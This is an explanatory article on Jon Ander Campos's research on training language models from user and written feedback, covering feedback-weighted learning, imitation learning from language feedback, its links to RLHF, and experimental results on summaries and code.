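# Jon Ander Campos and training language models from natural-language feedback

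## Who is Jon Ander Campos, and what has Campos worked on?

Jon Ander Campos is a researcher in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Campos received a doctorate from the University of the Basque Country in 2023 and then joined Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses. In 2022 and 2023, Campos wrote several papers with Jérémy Scheurer, Ethan Perez and others on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Models are usually trained on human judgement by asking people which of two answers is better. Campos and these co-authors tried using written comments on what is wrong with an answer or how to improve it. A comment can contain much more information than a choice between two answers, so a model that could learn from comments might need fewer comments than choices.

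### How human judgement enters a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. Developers first train it on very large amounts of text, mostly from the internet, in a stage called pre-training. In the doctoral thesis *Leveraging Feedback in Conversational Question Answering Systems*, Campos Tejedor (2023) calls word prediction a proxy objective because developers want correct and useful answers, but the training rewards text that resembles what people have written, including falsehoods and insults.

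Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In Sharma's *The Post-Training Frontier* (2026), a set of Stanford lecture slides, the last two stages are supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised finetuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, to make those answers more probable. Someone has to write the good answers, which is slow and sometimes too hard for the people writing them.

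Comparison feedback asks less of them. An annotator sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the chance that people prefer one output to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

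$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until this formula gives a high probability to the choices that people really made.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score highly. The model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. With $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_0$ for a frozen copy of it from before this stage, the quantity to maximise is

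$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - c \,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the frozen copy, and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the model may settle on odd outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

Best-of-N sampling uses the same reward model but leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N outputs, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This takes about N times as much compute as generating one output, but developers can limit the extra compute to training by finetuning the model on the highest-scoring outputs.

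### A doctorate on feedback from users

Campos came to this subject through work on systems that answer questions in conversation. A short biography on the conference-talk site Underline, written in the second year of the doctorate, lists master's-level studies in natural language processing at the University of the Basque Country and in AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, with Eneko Agirre and Arantxa Otegi as doctoral advisers. The title page of the finished thesis instead names Agirre and Gorka Azkune as supervisors, although Otegi co-wrote both of the papers on which the thesis is based. Campos defended the thesis on 5 June 2023, according to the University of the Basque Country's register of theses, *Defendatutako tesiak 2023 / Tesis defendidas en 2023*. Campos worked in the Ixa group, part of the university's HiTZ centre for language technology, made research visits to the French research organisation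 CNRS and to New York University, and did summer internships at Meta and Apple.

The thesis is about whether a system can keep improving after release by learning from its users. Such a system will encounter subjects that its training data did not cover, and Campos first needed data that reproduced this difficulty. DoQA, published in 2020, contains 2,437 dialogues with 10,917 questions about cooking, travel and films. Campos and colleagues gave real threads from the Stack Exchange forums to pairs of paid online workers. One worker asked questions about the thread's topic, and the other, who could see the forum's answer, replied by selecting passages from it. BERT, a pre-trained language model from Google, scored about 3 points lower when tested on a topic outside its training, and it remained far below human performance throughout.

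Campos also wrote Spot The Bot (2020) with eight co-authors. The paper presents a way to evaluate dialogue systems. Having people chat with each system is slow and expensive, so Jan Deriu and colleagues let the systems talk to each other and asked human judges to decide whether each speaker was a person or a machine. The method ranks systems by how long they pass for human. According to Ixa's list of publications, the paper received an honourable mention at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences.

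### Feedback-weighted learning

In *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning* (2020), Campos, Cho and colleagues developed a training method that relies only on users' feedback about whether an answer is correct. Users usually can't supply the correct answer to their own questions, but they may be able to tell whether the system's answer is right. Marking an answer correct gives as much information as a full label, while marking it incorrect gives far less because it rules out only one answer.

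The method applies to a classifier, a model that spreads probability $q(y \mid x)$ over a fixed set of possible answers. Question answering fits this form if the answer is a stretch of a given passage: one classifier picks its first word and another its last. Campos and colleagues begin by writing the users' verdicts as a target distribution:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ e^{-\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect} \end{cases}$$

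Here $\beta$ sets how much weight the feedback gets. Training should bring $q$ as close as possible to $p^*$, which means minimising $-\sum_y p^*(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x)$. But this sum runs over every possible answer, and users have judged only the answers the system showed them.

Importance sampling is the standard remedy. It estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another, and corrects for the mismatch by weighting each sample. The system draws its answers from the mixture $\hat{q} = \lambda q + (1-\lambda)U$, where $U$ gives every answer the same chance. It therefore shows users mostly its own best guesses, and now and then something it thought unlikely. The $k$-th answer receives the weight

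$$\omega_k = \frac{e^{\pm\beta}}{\hat{q}(y_k \mid x)}$$

with a plus sign if the user said "correct" and a minus sign otherwise. The training loss over $K$ judged answers is

$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\omega_k}{\sum_j \omega_j}\,\log q(y_k \mid x)$$

Lowering this loss raises the probability of the answers with large weights. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the unknown constant in $p^*$.

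Campos and colleagues got their best results with $\beta = 76$, though a wide range of values worked about as well. At 76, a correct answer outweighs an equally probable incorrect one by a factor of $e^{152}$, or roughly $10^{66}$, so a single correct answer among the samples determines almost the whole training step. If every sampled answer is wrong, the factor $e^{-\beta}$ cancels out, and the largest weights go to the wrong answers to which the system assigned the lowest probability.

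Campos and colleagues ran the experiments without users. They trained an initial system on 10 percent of a dataset and treated the other 90 percent as questions from the public. The system received a "correct" if its answer matched the reference answer, and for question answering the match had to be exact. They tuned the method on sorting Wikipedia articles into 219 categories, then moved to QuAC, a set of dialogues about people with Wikipedia articles. Finally, they trained the initial system on QuAC and simulated its release on DoQA, so it had to adapt to unfamiliar subjects. The scores below are F1 out of 100, which for question answering measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the reference.

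| Task | Initial system | After right-or-wrong feedback | Initial system finetuned on true answers | Trained from scratch on all true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting articles | 86.51 | 91.59 | 91.89 | 92.04 |
| QuAC, question alone | 46.76 | 49.33 | 53.66 | 54.50 |
| QuAC, with the previous exchange | 49.03 | 53.07 | 55.10 | 55.40 |
| DoQA, cooking | 39.79 | 49.66 | 50.63 | 50.33 |
| DoQA, films | 40.89 | 47.28 | 46.79 | 45.56 |
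| DoQA, travel | 35.64 | 47.19 | 47.12 | 46.10 |

Feedback helped in every case, but by different amounts. On QuAC, it recovered about two thirds of the improvement that true answers would have given when the previous exchange was included, and little more than a third when it wasn't. The gains on DoQA are more impressive, because feedback alone did as well as true answers for films and travel, and changes of subject are to be expected once a system is released. The COLING conference, which published the paper, named it an outstanding paper.

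The method needed a lot of feedback. Classifying articles took 50 passes with three sampled categories each, or 150 judgments per article, even though there were only 219 categories. Campos and colleagues concede that a system could find the right category by trying them all, but they argue that real users would soon abandon a system that gave improbable answers. Their method still needs many people to ask the same question and all of them to judge the reply correctly.

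### What happened when users made mistakes

Campos later showed in the thesis that the second of these conditions does not hold. People judged a question-answering system's replies without seeing the source passage, much as ordinary users would. An annotator who could see the passage then marked the correct answers. The judges had rejected about 21 percent of the correct replies and accepted about 25 percent of the incorrect ones.

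When Campos added errors at these rates to the simulation, feedback-weighted learning's score on sorting articles fell from 86.51 to 1.65. A revised version of the method, which gave more weight to verdicts on which users agreed, scored 90.22 on the same task. On question answering, the original method fell from 49.03 to 2.8, and the revised version scored only 3.9.

The weights explain the collapse. A wrong answer that a user accepts by mistake gets the same enormous boost as a right one, and wrong answers are far more numerous. If the system tried all 218 wrong categories for an article, users with a 25 percent error rate would mark about 54 of them correct. The problem also compounds, because a worse system shows users worse answers and then learns less from their feedback. Campos Tejedor attributes the difference between the two tasks to the initial systems, since the question-answering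 system was much weaker before it received any feedback. The simulation may have been too harsh in distributing errors at random. Real users presumably make more errors on hard questions than on easy ones, and a method could learn to allow for that.

### New York and the turn to written feedback

Kyunghyun Cho, a co-author of the 2020 paper, hosted Campos on visits to New York University. In the thesis acknowledgements, Campos thanks the collaborators met there: Angelica Chen, Ethan Perez, Jérémy Scheurer, Jun Shern Chan, Sam Bowman and Tomek Korbak. They and Cho co-wrote the papers on language feedback with Campos. In these papers, a model rewrites its own output using a person's comment and then trains on the result. Campos lists the papers in the thesis as work outside it.

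The thesis is the best record of Campos's own opinions on alignment and safety, because Campos seems to have no solo public talks, interviews or posts on those subjects. In it, Campos accepts that RLHF works but objects that a comparison "does not provide reasons for why a particular output is preferred", so the model may learn the wrong goal from a correct choice. Campos considers written feedback more natural and more informative.

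Campos is more cautious about the practical use of written feedback. Users of a released system will not write careful comments, and trained annotators are expensive. Campos therefore wanted to study comments written by language models, and noted that little was known about their limits. No one had yet formally compared written feedback with RLHF, a comparison Campos called crucial. Despite the failure with noisy verdicts, Campos remained interested in them because users can give them with almost no effort. The thesis lists better ways of handling them as future work.

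### Cohere

At Cohere, Campos has been one of many people credited on reports about new models. One is the 2024 report on Aya 23, a family of models for 23 languages that Cohere finetuned on multilingual instructions. *Command A* (2025) describes a model with 111 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It lists Campos alphabetically under "Team Cohere", without giving a role or linking Campos to a particular part of the work. Cohere asks readers to cite the report under the company's name.

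The post-training of Command A shows how far industrial practice had moved beyond a single round of RLHF. Cohere first finetuned the model to follow instructions, then trained six specialist copies for areas such as code, mathematics and safety, and merged them by combining their parameters. It then trained six more specialists with reinforcement learning and merged those too. The rewards came from automatic checks where a computer could verify the answer, as in mathematics and code, and from comparisons for safety and multilingual work. Finally, to improve the writing style, Cohere finetuned the model on best-of-N outputs, then alternated between two kinds of preference training until human evaluators' ratings stopped rising.

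Self-improving Robust Preference Optimisation resembles the papers on language feedback in that it trains a model to revise answers. Developers train one policy to improve answers and another to write answers that the first cannot improve. The finished model can also revise its own answer several times before a user sees it. But a model of people's preferences determines whether a revision is an improvement, and nobody writes comments on the answers.

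Campos has also kept up research with former colleagues in the Basque Country on benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its scores. In a 2023 paper, Campos and co-authors called for measuring the problem on every benchmark. Campos also co-organised a 2024 workshop that gathered 566 reports of contaminated data and models.

Campos returned to written criticism in two papers from 2025. In one, Campos and colleagues at Cohere and elsewhere found that reward models became more accurate when given criticism written by other language models. In the other, Lisa Alazraki, Campos and others showed language models wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that the models did better when the mistakes were not explained.

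## How is a language model trained on written feedback?

A written comment can't serve as a training example by itself. Finetuning needs good outputs to imitate, and a comment only describes how a bad output should change. Campos and co-authors therefore finetuned on outputs that a language model had rewritten to follow the comments. They call the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback, or ILF. Their post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, is titled *Imitation learning from language feedback* and describes this cycle:

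1. The model that developers want to improve writes an output for a task.
2. A person writes a comment on the output, in any form.
3. A refinement model takes the task, the output and the comment, and writes several new versions, called refinements.
4. A scorer picks one refinement.
5. Developers finetune the original model to produce that refinement from the task alone.

The finetuning examples contain neither the comment nor the first output, so the model learns to write the better version straight away, without needing comments from users. Developers can repeat the cycle with the finetuned model, although nearly all the published experiments stop after one round.

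### An example from programming

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, give the example of a Python function that should add up the three smallest positive numbers in a list. The first attempt was:

```python
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

This sorts the list and adds the first three entries. It returns the right answer, 37, for the sample list in the task description (10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7), because every number there is positive. For a list such as −5, 0, 3, 4, 8, it returns −2 when the answer should be 15. The comment explains that the code adds the three smallest numbers of any sign, and ends: "It needs to disregard negatives and 0." The repaired program has one more line, just before the sort:

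```python
    lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]
```

The comment identifies the mistake in this program and almost states the fix. Right-or-wrong feedback, as in Campos's earlier work, could only have shown that the program was incorrect.

### Four papers and three ways to pick a refinement

Jérémy Scheurer, Campos, Jun Shern Chan, Angelica Chen, Kyunghyun Cho and Ethan Perez presented the first version of the method, for summaries, at a 2022 workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Tomasz Korbak joined the same six for a much larger study of summaries in 2023. Samuel Bowman joined those seven for the code paper, which Chen and colleagues posted on 28 March 2023. The same eight then merged the two 2023 studies into a journal article, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2024 with Chen and Scheurer as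 equal first authors. The article supersedes the code paper.

The main change between versions was in how the authors picked a refinement.

| Version | Who wrote the comments | Refinements per comment | How the authors picked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2022 | The authors | 20 | Similarity to the comment |
| Summaries, 2023 | Paid annotators | 5 | A language model's answer to a yes-or-no question |
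| Code, 2023 | Paid annotators | 30 | Unit tests |

The authors measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They kept the refinement whose numbers best matched those of the comment. This works if the comment describes what the better text should contain. A summary that mentions an apology will resemble the comment "mention that the sister apologised". But the comment "leave out the sister" also resembles summaries about the sister, and "too long" doesn't resemble any good summary. Similarity is the least general of the three methods because a differently phrased comment can make it fail on a task it normally handles. In 2022, the authors' own comments often described the ideal text. The annotators' comments in 2023 were more varied, and similarity did no better than a random pick.

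The replacement, InstructRM, is a language model trained to follow instructions. Its input includes the first summary, the comment and a refinement, followed by a question about whether the refinement incorporates the comment. The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

Small changes in the question's wording can shift these probabilities, so the researchers averaged the score over five versions. A yes-or-no question works just as well for a comment that asks for a deletion. But the score mostly measures whether the refinement follows the comment, so a refinement that follows bad advice can still score well.

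Code can be checked more strictly with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. If several refinements passed, Chen and colleagues chose one at random. Tests don't depend on the wording of the comment or on a model's judgement, but they exist only where a computer can check the answer. A refinement can also pass without using the comment, for example by solving the task in a completely different way.

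The journal version covers both tasks with a quality threshold $\gamma$. People comment only on outputs that score below $\gamma$, and developers keep only refinements that reach it. The researchers applied this filter to code. For summaries, they assumed that every first attempt could be improved and collected a comment on each.

The choice of refinement model also varied. For code, the researchers finetuned two copies of CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters. One copy learned to make repairs from 44 examples in which annotators had both commented on a program and fixed it with as few edits as possible. The other was the final model. This version of ILF needed some human-written corrections as well as comments, although Chen and colleagues showed in the journal version that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could make the repairs without such training. For summaries, an instruction-tuned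 version of GPT-3 called FeedME wrote the first attempts and the refinements, and also served as InstructRM. OpenAI did not let outsiders finetune FeedME, so the researchers finetuned the original GPT-3 instead, which meant that it learned from corrections to another model's mistakes.

### The method as a search for a target distribution

In both the code paper and the journal version, Chen and colleagues justify ILF by starting from the outputs that they would like the model to produce. Let $x$ be a task, $y$ an output and $R(x,y)$ a score for the output's quality. They define a target distribution in which better outputs are more probable:

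$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta R(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R(x,y)}$ over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the target favours high scores. Campos's feedback-weighted learning has the same target, with $R = 1$ for a correct answer and $R = -1$ for an incorrect one.

Training should bring the model's own distribution, $\pi(y\mid x)$, close to the target. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

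$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi^*(y\mid x) \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training can change only $\pi$, so minimising the divergence amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(x) = -\sum_y \pi^*(y\mid x)\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

Averaged over tasks, this is the usual loss for supervised finetuning, with examples drawn from the target. Unfortunately, nobody can draw examples from the target, because that would mean scoring every possible output. Chen and colleagues turn to importance sampling, as Campos had done in 2020, and draw from a proposal distribution $q$ instead. Comments enter the mathematics through the proposal:

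$$q(y_1\mid x) = \sum_{y_0,\,f} \pi(y_0\mid x)\; h(f\mid x,y_0)\; \rho(y_1\mid x,y_0,f)$$

In this formula, $y_0$ is the first output, $f$ the comment and $y_1$ the refinement. $h$ is the probability that a person writes comment $f$, and $\rho$ is the probability that the refinement model then writes $y_1$. One pass through the first three steps of ILF draws one sample from $q$, so there is no need to compute the sum. For code, ILF also discards any sample in which the first program passes the tests or the refinement fails them.

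The weight of the $i$-th refinement, $y_i$, should be proportional to $e^{\beta R(x,y_i)}/q(y_i\mid x)$. The denominator is a problem, because it does require the sum over every first output and every comment that a person might write. Chen and colleagues assume that $q$ is roughly constant across the refinements, so that it cancels:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R(x,y_j)}}$$

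Suppose three refinements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. At $\beta = 1$ their weights are about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, so all three contribute to training. At $\beta = 20$ the weights are about 0.998, 0.002 and 0. As $\beta$ grows, the loss approaches $-\log \pi(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)$, the loss for finetuning on the best refinement alone, as ILF does in practice.

### What the constant proposal leaves out

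One of the journal's reviewers objected that this mathematics was "not very related to the method", because the method never divides by $q$. In *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses*, the authors reply that human comments are consistently good, so they can treat all the refinements as equally good. This does not answer the objection, because two refinements of equal quality can have very different probabilities, for instance when one uses more common wording. And if all the refinements were equally good, there would be no reason to score them.

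The missing correction can matter a great deal when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the refinement model writes the three refinements above with relative probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The correct weights at $\beta = 1$ are about 0.17, 0.26 and 0.57, so the worst refinement should get the most weight, because the refinement model rarely writes it. Without the correction, training moves the model towards a distribution proportional to $q(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)}$, which depends on how likely the refinement model is to write each refinement as well as on the refinement's quality.

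At $\beta = 20$, the best refinement would get more than 99 percent of the weight even with the correction, so ILF would still choose it. However, the refinement model writes only five refinements, and the best of them may be far from the best possible output. The derivation reasonably explains why one would finetune on the highest-scoring refinement, but it doesn't establish that the finetuned model comes close to the target.

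### The method as Bayesian inference

The 2023 paper on summaries arrives at the same procedure by another route. Let $I = 1$ mean that an output is of high quality by human standards. The authors want to maximise $\log p(I=1\mid x)$, the log-probability that the model's output for task $x$ is good. This is hard to do directly, so they use a lower bound that holds for any distribution $q$:

$$\log p(I=1\mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,p(I=1\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

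Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard procedure for raising such a bound. It alternates between an E-step, which improves $q$ while the model stays fixed, and an M-step, which improves the model while $q$ stays fixed. In ILF, collecting comments and selecting refinements serves as the E-step:

$$q(y_1\mid x) \propto \sum_{y_0,\,f} \pi_{\text{old}}(y_0\mid x)\; h(f\mid x,y_0)\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y_1\mid x,y_0,f)\; e^{\beta R(x,y_0,f,y_1)}$$

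The model from the previous round, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes both the first output and the refinement. The score $R$ now depends on the comment too, as InstructRM's score does. Best-of-N sampling over the refinements approximates a draw from $q$. In the M-step, training can change only the $\log \pi(y\mid x)$ term of the bound, so raising the bound means finetuning on the selected refinements.

This derivation never divides by $q$, so it doesn't need a constant proposal. Its weak point is the E-step. The ideal $q$ is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of the model's outputs given that they are good. If each E-step finds the posterior, EM never makes good outputs less likely between rounds. ILF uses a different $q$, and the authors argue only informally that it is an improvement, because the first output is already reasonable and the comment is informative, so the refinement should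 be better. Misleading comments would undermine this argument.

### The parallel with RLHF

The authors present the Bayesian derivation as a link between ILF and RLHF. It draws on Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, who studied the penalty term in RLHF. With the reward $r$, frozen copy $\pi_0$ and penalty size $c$ from the RLHF formula, the best possible result is the distribution

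$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/c}}{Z(x)}$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, the reward acts as evidence, and the result is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. If $J$ is the average reward minus the penalty, solving the formula above for $r$ and substituting gives

$$J = -c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) + c\log Z(x)$$

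The last term doesn't depend on the model in training, so maximising $J$ means minimising the divergence from $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}$.

RLHF and ILF can therefore both be understood as choosing a target distribution and then moving the model towards it. Korbak and colleagues value this view because it separates two kinds of failure: the target may misrepresent what people want, or training may not bring the model close to the target.

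It also weakens a contrast that Chen and colleagues draw in the journal version of ILF. They write that reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest reward, while ILF trains a model to give diverse good outputs. Korbak and colleagues show that reinforcement learning collapses onto the highest-scoring text without a penalty, but keeps some of the original model's variety with the penalty. ILF's target also concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as $\beta$ grows.

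The methods still differ in an important way, because the target $e^{\beta R}$ does not contain the original model. If unit tests provide the score, a clean program and one padded with pointless lines are equally probable under this target, as long as both pass. RLHF's target would favour the one the original model was more likely to write. The Bayesian derivation of ILF is closer to RLHF in this respect, because the earlier model writes the refinements and so makes natural ones more likely.

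RLHF and ILF also measure divergence in opposite directions. RLHF minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, while supervised methods such as ILF minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is each method's own target. The direction matters if the model can't match the target exactly. RLHF heavily penalises the model for producing outputs that are improbable under the target, so the model may settle on a few safe ones. ILF penalises the model for missing outputs that the target favours, so the model tends to cover them all, even if it also produces some bad ones.

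Neither derivation measures how much a comment helps. The finetuning loss would be the same if people wrote the corrected outputs themselves, and Chen and colleagues describe comments as an easier way to get good ones.

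## What did the experiments on summaries and code find?

The experiments used language models from 2020 to 2022, chiefly GPT-3, its instruction-tuned version FeedME, and CodeGen-Mono. Models in 2026 are far more capable, so the comparisons between training methods are more informative today than the scores. Many scores are followed by ± and a standard error, which estimates how much the result would vary by chance. A gap of less than about two standard errors may well be due to chance.

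### Could the models follow a comment at all?

ILF can only work if the refinement model does what the comment asks. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. A program generated sentences with up to ten offensive words, and the model had to remove the one, two or three words named in the instruction. Its output counted as correct only if it matched the target text exactly. For example, when told to remove "jerk" from "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot", the model had to continue "You are" with "such a nice person and an idiot".

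GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, and FeedME at the same size succeeded 35.6 percent of the time. Versions with about 6.7 billion parameters scored 8.7 and 5.4 percent, and the smaller ones stayed below 3 percent. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues got almost the same figures when they repeated the test in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). Both papers therefore use only the largest models for summaries.

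The test doesn't prove that a model needs 175 billion parameters to use feedback. It required an exact match, so a misplaced comma made an answer wrong, and none of these models had been trained to revise text from comments. A model with 6.1 billion parameters later learned to repair programs from comments after 44 examples.

### One hundred comments in 2022

The first test on real text used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own summaries. FeedME summarised 100 posts, two of the researchers commented on the summaries, and FeedME used each comment to write 20 refinements of the summary. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 on the refinement most similar to each comment, then had the finetuned model summarise 100 new posts.

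The ILF-finetuned model won against the Reddit users' summaries 51.0 ± 5.0 percent of the time, compared with 19.0 percent for GPT-3 without finetuning, 35.0 percent for FeedME, and 44.0 percent for GPT-3 finetuned on FeedME's first summaries. The last of these baselines is the most useful because the two finetuned models differ only in whether their training summaries had been revised. In a direct comparison, the ILF model won 57.0 ± 5.0 percent of the time, only 1.4 standard errors above an even split.

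Scheurer and colleagues describe the result as roughly human-level summarization from 100 comments. But only one person, an author of the paper, judged the final summaries, and the Reddit users' summaries were an easy standard to meet.

### The same number of comments from hired annotators

For the 2023 paper, Scheurer and colleagues hired 31 annotators through the data-labelling company Surge AI and spent about $40,000 on data and evaluations. The annotators also wrote ideal summaries, which evaluators preferred to the Reddit users' summaries 72 percent of the time. The annotators' summaries became the new standard of comparison, and the test set grew to 698 posts.

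With 100 refinements, ILF had a win rate of 19.6 ± 1.5 percent, the same as finetuning on FeedME's first summaries. FeedME did slightly better, at 22.5 ± 1.6 percent. All the win rates fell because the reference summaries were stronger, but that doesn't explain why ILF lost its lead over the other methods.

The researchers suspect that differences in the comments explain the papers' different results. In 2022, the researchers wrote detailed comments under instructions to say how the summary could be improved. One comment listed a deletion and four additions. In 2023, annotators described the single most important shortcoming in any way they liked, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. The prompts, training settings, judges and method of picking refinements also changed, so the two papers can't show which difference mattered. Chance could also have produced ILF's small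 lead over finetuning on first summaries in 2022.

### Five thousand comments

In the main experiment of 2023, the FeedME model generated three summaries of each of 5,000 posts. For each post, one annotator chose the better of two summaries, commented on the third, and wrote an ideal summary. The researchers could therefore compare training on choices, comments and human-written summaries that came from the same people and covered the same posts. About 77 percent of the comments concerned missing information, and 16 percent concerned factual errors.

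Evaluators rated the results twice, with a different set of methods each time. The table gives win rates against the annotators' ideal summaries, in percent.

| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME | 22.5 ± 1.6 | Not rated |
| GPT-3 finetuned on FeedME's first summaries | 27.3 ± 1.7 | Not rated |
| GPT-3 finetuned on human summaries | 28.9 ± 1.7 | 35.4 ± 1.8 |
| GPT-3 finetuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3 ± 1.7 | 36.0 ± 1.8 |
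| Best-of-64 from FeedME | Above ILF | 45.1 ± 1.9 |
| ILF with best-of-64 | Not rated | 50.8 ± 1.9 |

Scheurer and colleagues claim that ILF outperforms finetuning on human summaries. In the first evaluation, ILF's win rate was 2.4 points higher. If the errors in the two win rates are independent, the standard error of this gap is also about 2.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In the second evaluation, the gap shrank to 0.6 points. Both evaluations rated the same summaries from these two models, yet ILF's win rate was 4.7 points higher in the second and the other model's was 6.5 points higher. Scheurer and colleagues attribute this to noise in human judgements, so the standard errors probably understate the uncertainty.

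The data better support the weaker claim that refinements were about as good for training as summaries written by people. This is still surprising, because the human summaries were much better. On a separate set of posts, evaluators preferred the human summaries to FeedME's first summaries 83.2 percent of the time, while they preferred the selected refinements to those first summaries 69.1 percent of the time.

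The authors attribute this to refinements being easier for GPT-3 to imitate than human summaries. Before finetuning, its average loss was 1.37 on refinements and 1.61 on human summaries, so the refinements were already more predictable to it. After finetuning, the model trained on refinements still predicted new refinements better than the model trained on human summaries predicted new human summaries. A model may therefore learn more from examples it can imitate, even if they are not as good.

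ILF beat FeedME by 8.8 points, but finetuning GPT-3 on FeedME's unrevised summaries also beat FeedME, by 4.8 points. Part of ILF's gain therefore came from something about finetuning on this kind of post rather than from the comments.

### What best-of-64 added

The researchers used the comparison feedback, a set of 5,000 choices, to train a reward model based on OPT, an open language model with 13 billion parameters. It predicted annotators' choices on new pairs 73.4 percent of the time. The same model trained on 90,000 comparisons from an earlier dataset of Reddit summaries was right only 68.6 percent of the time, so the two groups of annotators seem to have wanted different things from a summary.

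FeedME then wrote 64 summaries of each test post, and the reward model picked one. This method scored 45.1 percent, 9 points higher than ILF alone, but used much more compute per summary. Drawing the 64 summaries from the ILF model instead raised the score to 50.8 percent, on a par with the annotators' own summaries.

Scheurer and colleagues conclude that comments and comparisons teach a model different things, so their benefits add up. The combined method beat best-of-64 from FeedME by 5.7 points, about twice the standard error of the gap. But the researchers did not try best-of-64 with the model finetuned on human summaries or the one finetuned on first summaries. Either might have improved as much, which would mean that the comments contributed little to the gain.

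The researchers also finetuned a model to comment on a first summary and then refine it. They hoped that writing the comment first would improve the refinement, but the win rate was only 26.1 percent.

### How much did the comments themselves help?

A model may improve a summary simply because someone asks it to try again. Both papers tested for this by comparing several kinds of refinement with the first summary. These are the refinements' win rates over the first summary, in percent.

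| Text compared with the first summary | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement without a comment | 50.3 ± 2.6 | 59.4 ± 2.1 |
| Refinement with a comment, picked at random | 60.5 ± 3.0 | 63.9 ± 2.0 |
| Refinement with a comment, picked by score | 67.0 ± 3.1 | 69.1 ± 1.9 |
| Human summary | 60.8 ± 3.4 | 83.2 ± 1.7 |

In the 2023 experiments, asking for a better summary without giving a comment gave a win rate 9.4 points above 50%. Including the comment added 4.5 points, and picking the best of five refinements added another 5.2. The comment seemed to matter more in the 2022 experiments, but FeedME often copied the first summary exactly when it had no comment, which made the no-comment baseline easier to beat.

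The comments had a clearer effect on the content of the refinements. In 2023, refinements addressed the comment's most important point 30.8 percent of the time when the model had not seen the comment, and 49.6 percent when it had. Selection, the best method, raised this to 57.4 percent. So the model used the comments, but following one improved the summary less than might be expected, perhaps because the model often fixed the same problem without seeing the comment.

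These tests cover only the refinements used as training data. Measuring what the comments contribute to the finished model would require finetuning another copy of GPT-3 on refinements written without comments, and neither paper includes that experiment.

Length also complicates the results. The refinement InstructRM picked beat a random one 56.0 ± 3.0 percent of the time, while the longest of the five did so 65.0 ± 2.7 percent of the time. Most comments asked for missing information, so a longer refinement was more likely to contain it. Evaluators may also simply have preferred longer summaries, and the win rates are not adjusted for length.

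### Repeated rounds

Scheurer and colleagues also repeated the ILF cycle, with 100 new comments per round. They compared each resulting model with one trained on the same number of refinements from the first round.

A model trained on one round of refinements and then on a second had a win rate of 53.2 ± 1.9 percent against a model trained on two successive batches from the first round. But it did no better than a model trained on all 200 first-round refinements at once, against which its win rate was 49.4 percent. A model trained on three rounds had a win rate of 50.9 percent against one trained on 300 first-round refinements.

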